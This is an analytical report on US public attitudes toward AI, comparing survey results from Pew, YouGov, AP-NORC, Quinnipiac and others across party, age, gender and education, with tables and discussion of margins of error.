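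But people answer along party lines when a question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. The center emphasizes that this 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues it tested, but it was more than nine times the same survey's gap on whether AI's impact would be negative. Some of the gap is just a preference for Harris or Trump, but it shows how quickly AI could become an ordinary partisan issue if voters came to see it as a choice between the parties.

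An experiment could separate the effect of party cues from other influences, for example by describing the same AI policy to two random groups and telling only one of them that Trump supports it. None of these polls did that. The Tech Oversight Project mentioned Trump to everyone, and Engagious compared arguments for AI policy, not endorsements. The case for party cues therefore rests on timing, and many other things happened in the same months.

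### Rivalry with China

Republicans may see the same dangers as Democrats but fear falling behind China more. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, but the public was split on whether slowing down was acceptable if it meant falling behind. Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. Asked whether to pause development, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters said yes, a gap of 14 points. That is only slightly wider than the 10-point gap on the risk to humanity, so the poll offers only limited support for this explanation.

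*Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between the parties in a May Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters. Although 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the US to coordinate with other countries on AI, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. Engagious likewise found that conservatives worried more than liberals that China or another rival would obtain chips and use them against the US.

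Despite the rivalry, 8 in 10 voters in an earlier Fox News poll preferred careful development, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Majorities in every group chose careful development.

Concern about China can help explain why fewer Republicans tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, since that answer sounds like support for slowing down. It can't easily explain why so few of them call the risks "very serious" in YouGov's poll, because someone can want to beat China in AI and still say that AI is dangerous.

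### Is the gap still growing?

Most of the apparent growth in the partisan gap over the pace of AI is probably a difference between pollsters. In May 2026, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. In September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%, a gap of 22. But the two pollsters use different panels, and their respondents used the answers differently, with 2% telling YouGov that AI was moving too slowly and 8% telling AP-NORC the same. If the change were real, Republican worry would have fallen by 14 points during four months of increasingly alarming news. Annenberg found that Republicans moved the other way over the spring and early summer, toward favoring more regulation and fewer data centers.

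Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI in Pew's June 2025 survey. This may have been lasting agreement, or it may have been the point where rising Democratic concern passed falling Republican concern. If the trends of the previous two years had continued, the parties would have separated by 7 points a year. By June 2026, about 54% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans would have been more concerned than excited, and the national figure would have stayed near 50%.

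Pew Research Center (2026) found that the actual figure was 52%. The two-point rise is close to the margin of error. If it is real, either Republicans stopped becoming less concerned, which would point to lasting agreement between the parties, or Democrats' concern grew faster than before, which would point to a wider gap.

Other evidence of agreement from late 2025 doesn't rule out a growing divide. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found the parties almost level on AI's risks that October, four months after Pew's survey. If the parties had been level at the time of Pew's survey and then moved apart by 7 points a year, the gap would have been only 2 or 3 points by October, too small for the Wisconsin survey to detect.

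Responses to Pew's question about companies make it more plausible that the parties were moving past each other in 2024 than that they had reached a consensus. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answer that year, but by February 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical and Republicans less so, by similar amounts.

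## Differences by age, gender and education

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. But over those three years the share rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The table shows the share in each age group, from surveys by Pew Research Center.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Oldest minus youngest |
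|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 |

The 4-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults in 2026 has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the two groups may now be equally concerned. The least concerned are people aged 50 to 64, who were nearly the most concerned in 2023. Only about a fifth of that age group turns over in three years, too few to explain a 12-point fall in concern, so many people must have changed their minds. Most of the movement was toward "equally concerned and excited", an answer that someone can give while still worrying a lot. The share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 25% in 2021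 to 11% in 2026.

### Why the age pattern depends on the question

Young adults are the most pessimistic about what AI will do to society. In February 2026, 48% of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be negative, compared with 38% of people aged 50 to 64 and 35% of those 65 and over. Part of this gap exists because more older people were unsure (21% of the oldest group and 8% of the youngest). Among people who gave an opinion, 52% of the youngest and 44% of the oldest expected a negative impact, which reduces the gap from 13 points to 8. The same adjustment nearly removes the gap on personal harm. Overall, 37% of the youngest and 28% of the oldest expected AI to be bad for them, but among those who gave an opinion, the shares were 43% and 41%.

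Young adults have also become more pessimistic about jobs. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among people 65 and over it rose from 58% to 63%. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found a wider gap, with 81% of Gen Z (born 1997 to 2008) and 66% of baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) expecting fewer job opportunities. But only 26% of Gen Z workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, compared with 30% of all workers. Perhaps many of them are more worried about finding their next job than about losing their current one.

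Fortune reports, in a passage about the pace of AI development, that people under 30 expressed more concern than people 60 or older in AP-NORC's September poll. This seems to conflict with Pew's series, in which the oldest group still has the highest figure. The main reason is that Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and older people have little excitement to offset their concern. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately. The share who were "very concerned" hardly varied with age (35% of Gen Z, 39% of baby boomers), but the share who were "not excited at all" rose from 26% of Gen Z to 34% of baby boomers and 50% of people born before 1946.

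The difference in questions is not the whole explanation, though, because Pew also asked about pace in February and found almost no difference by age, with 61% to 65% of every age group saying AI was advancing too quickly. Young adults may have become more worried between February and September, which would fit the trend in the table, or the two panels may differ.

Young people are pessimistic about AI, but YouGov (2026) found in February that they were more likely than older adults to trust it and to expect it to help the economy, although most people in every age group had little trust in it. Someone can trust a chatbot to answer a question and still expect AI to take jobs. Young people are more opposed than older people to military uses. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69% of Gen Z opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, while people born before 1946 favored it by 47% to 32%.

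### Gender

Women are more negative about AI than men on most questions, and the gap is wider on expected benefits than on expected harms. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 29% of men and 17% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally, while 27% of men and 33% of women expected a negative one. For society, 22% of men and 11% of women expected a positive impact, while 36% of men and 43% of women expected a negative one. Women were also more likely to say that AI is advancing too quickly (68%, compared with 58% of men).

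The fact that fewer women than men have tried a chatbot can't explain much of the gender gap in views of AI. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used one, but by February 2026 the shares were 50% and 47%, and women were still more negative. How people use chatbots might explain more, since 27% of men and 20% of women used one daily, and men were more likely to say that chatbots made them productive (35% to 25%). However, Pew notes that the same gender difference appears in its surveys of AI experts, who are presumably all familiar with the technology.

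A regression can test this explanation by comparing men and women who use AI equally often. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 and averaged their concern, on a scale from 1 to 7, about eight scenarios, such as robots caring for the elderly or fake photos and audio clips influencing an election. People who used tools like ChatGPT were less concerned, but women were still 0.27 points more concerned than men with AI use, party, education, income, race and religiosity held constant. The regression also controlled for views on precaution and innovation, which may partly explain why women worry more, so the full difference was probably larger.

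Causation may also run the other way, with worry affecting use. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), a study of British survey data, found that the gender gap in frequent personal use of generative AI was 5.3 points overall but 9.3 points among people concerned about its environmental impact. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a larger increase in use among women than among men. According to the study, this doesn't prove that changing women's attitudes would change their use.

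An explanation based on risk has better evidence. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes a study by Beatrice Magistro and colleagues of roughly 3,000 Americans and Canadians. According to Caltech, YouGov recruited them from an opt-in panel in November 2023. To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked people to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. They also looked at exposure to AI's possible harms, such as losing a job, and concluded that risk aversion and exposure both help explain why women see more risk in AI.

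The researchers then varied how certain it was that AI would create jobs. When the gains were guaranteed, men and women supported AI about equally, but when the gains were uncertain, women's support fell more than men's. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the gap changed with the information people received. But the experiment concerned employment, and its result may not apply to privacy or human extinction. The difference it explains is also modest. According to NDTV, men averaged 4.38 and women 4.87 on a ten-point scale of whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

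Quinnipiac's results fit the idea that women feel more exposed. Among employed people, 39% of women and 23% of men were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. Exposure to harm online may matter too. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germany and the United States, found that women were more likely than men to support moderation of AI's output, especially to ensure safety and reduce bias. The study attributes this to experiences such as online harassment. However, women could favor moderation without being more worried about AI in general.

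### Education

People with and without a college degree are about equally likely to be "very concerned" about AI, but they differ on more specific questions, and the direction of the gap varies by question. The table shows gaps in Quinnipiac's March poll, in percentage points. A positive number means the first group named was more likely to give the answer.

| Answer | Democrats vs. Republicans | Women vs. men | Gen Z vs. baby boomers | Degree vs. no degree |
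|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | +21 | +12 | −4 | +1 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | +29 | +3 | +4 | +9 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | +17 | +9 | +15 | +5 |
| More harm than good in health care | +10 | +17 | +7 | −8 |
| More harm than good in daily life | +7 | +12 | −3 | −7 |
| More harm than good in education | +9 | +10 | +8 | 0 |
| Can hardly ever trust information from AI | −1 | 0 | −8 | −13 |

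The margin of error is roughly 7 points for the gaps by gender and degree and around 10 for those by party and generation, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The differences by education are clearest on trust and regulation. Thirty-two percent of people without a degree thought they could hardly ever trust information from AI, compared with 19% of graduates, yet graduates were more likely to want the government to do more (80% to 71%). Graduates seem to find AI more useful without being less worried about it. They were more likely to be excited about it (43% to 31%), and half of employed graduates used it at work, compared with 22% of other workers.

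Palm and colleagues found much the same thing two years earlier. People with more education were more likely to support developing AI and to think its benefits outweigh its risks, but they were not clearly more or less concerned about it. Lack of knowledge about AI does not fully explain people's worry either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

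The pattern on regulation also appears outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support for regulating AI rose with education, income and age, and had no clear link to gender. The study did not measure worry, and its results by group combine all seven countries, with only 2,012 American respondents. Still, the lack of a clear gender gap matches Quinnipiac's result on regulation, where women and men were 3 points apart. Women worry more about AI than men do, but they do not seem to want much more government action.

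Pew's February tables report results by income, not education. Upper-income adults were the least likely to expect harm to society, at 33%, compared with 42% of middle-income and 40% of lower-income adults. Higher income may therefore explain some of the optimism that seems to come with a degree. But when Palm and colleagues compared people with the same education, those with higher incomes were slightly more concerned, so the effects of income and education are hard to separate.

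### Overlap with party

A rough calculation suggests that party explains little of the greater worry among women and young adults, although both groups lean Democratic. Suppose the share of Democrats is 10 points higher among women than among men, and the share of Republicans 10 points lower. The 21-point partisan gap in the share who are very concerned would then produce a gender gap of about 2 points (0.10 × 21), but the actual gender gap was 12 points. For party to account for all of it, women and men would have to differ in party by 57 points, far more than they do.

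Party can explain even less of the gender and age gaps in Pew's February survey. In that survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm society, a difference of 6 points. The gap was 7 points between men and women, and 13 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Even if every woman were a Democrat and every man a Republican, party alone would produce a gender gap of only 6 points.

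Palm and colleagues also found a gender difference that remained after they controlled for party. Party made no measurable difference to concern in their survey, but they collected their data in May 2024, and the partisan gap on several questions has widened since then. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found no link between ideology and support for regulation, but an average over seven countries could easily hide a divide in one of them.

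Age and party may overlap more in how concern has changed over time than in the gaps between groups. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of people more concerned than excited rose by 5 points among both Democrats and adults under 30. It fell by 9 points among Republicans and by 7 among people aged 50 to 64. These could be largely the same people, with young Democrats becoming more worried and middle-aged Republicans less so. Concern among people 65 and over, who also tend to lean Republican, fell by only 5 points in those two years and then rose again, which is some evidence against this explanation. Pew publishes its results separately by party, age and gender, so they don't show whether young Republicans have become as worried as young Democrats.

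Whether Americans' worry about AI differs more by party or by gender depends partly on the level of worry measured. In Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned, by 21 points, while the gender gap was 12 points. When people who were "somewhat concerned" are included, the gender gap is larger, at 14 points (87% of women and 73% of men), compared with 11 points between the parties (89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans). Men were also more likely than Republicans to be worried only a little or not at all. The partisan gap was widest on regulation, where it reached 29 points, far more than any difference by gender, generation or education.
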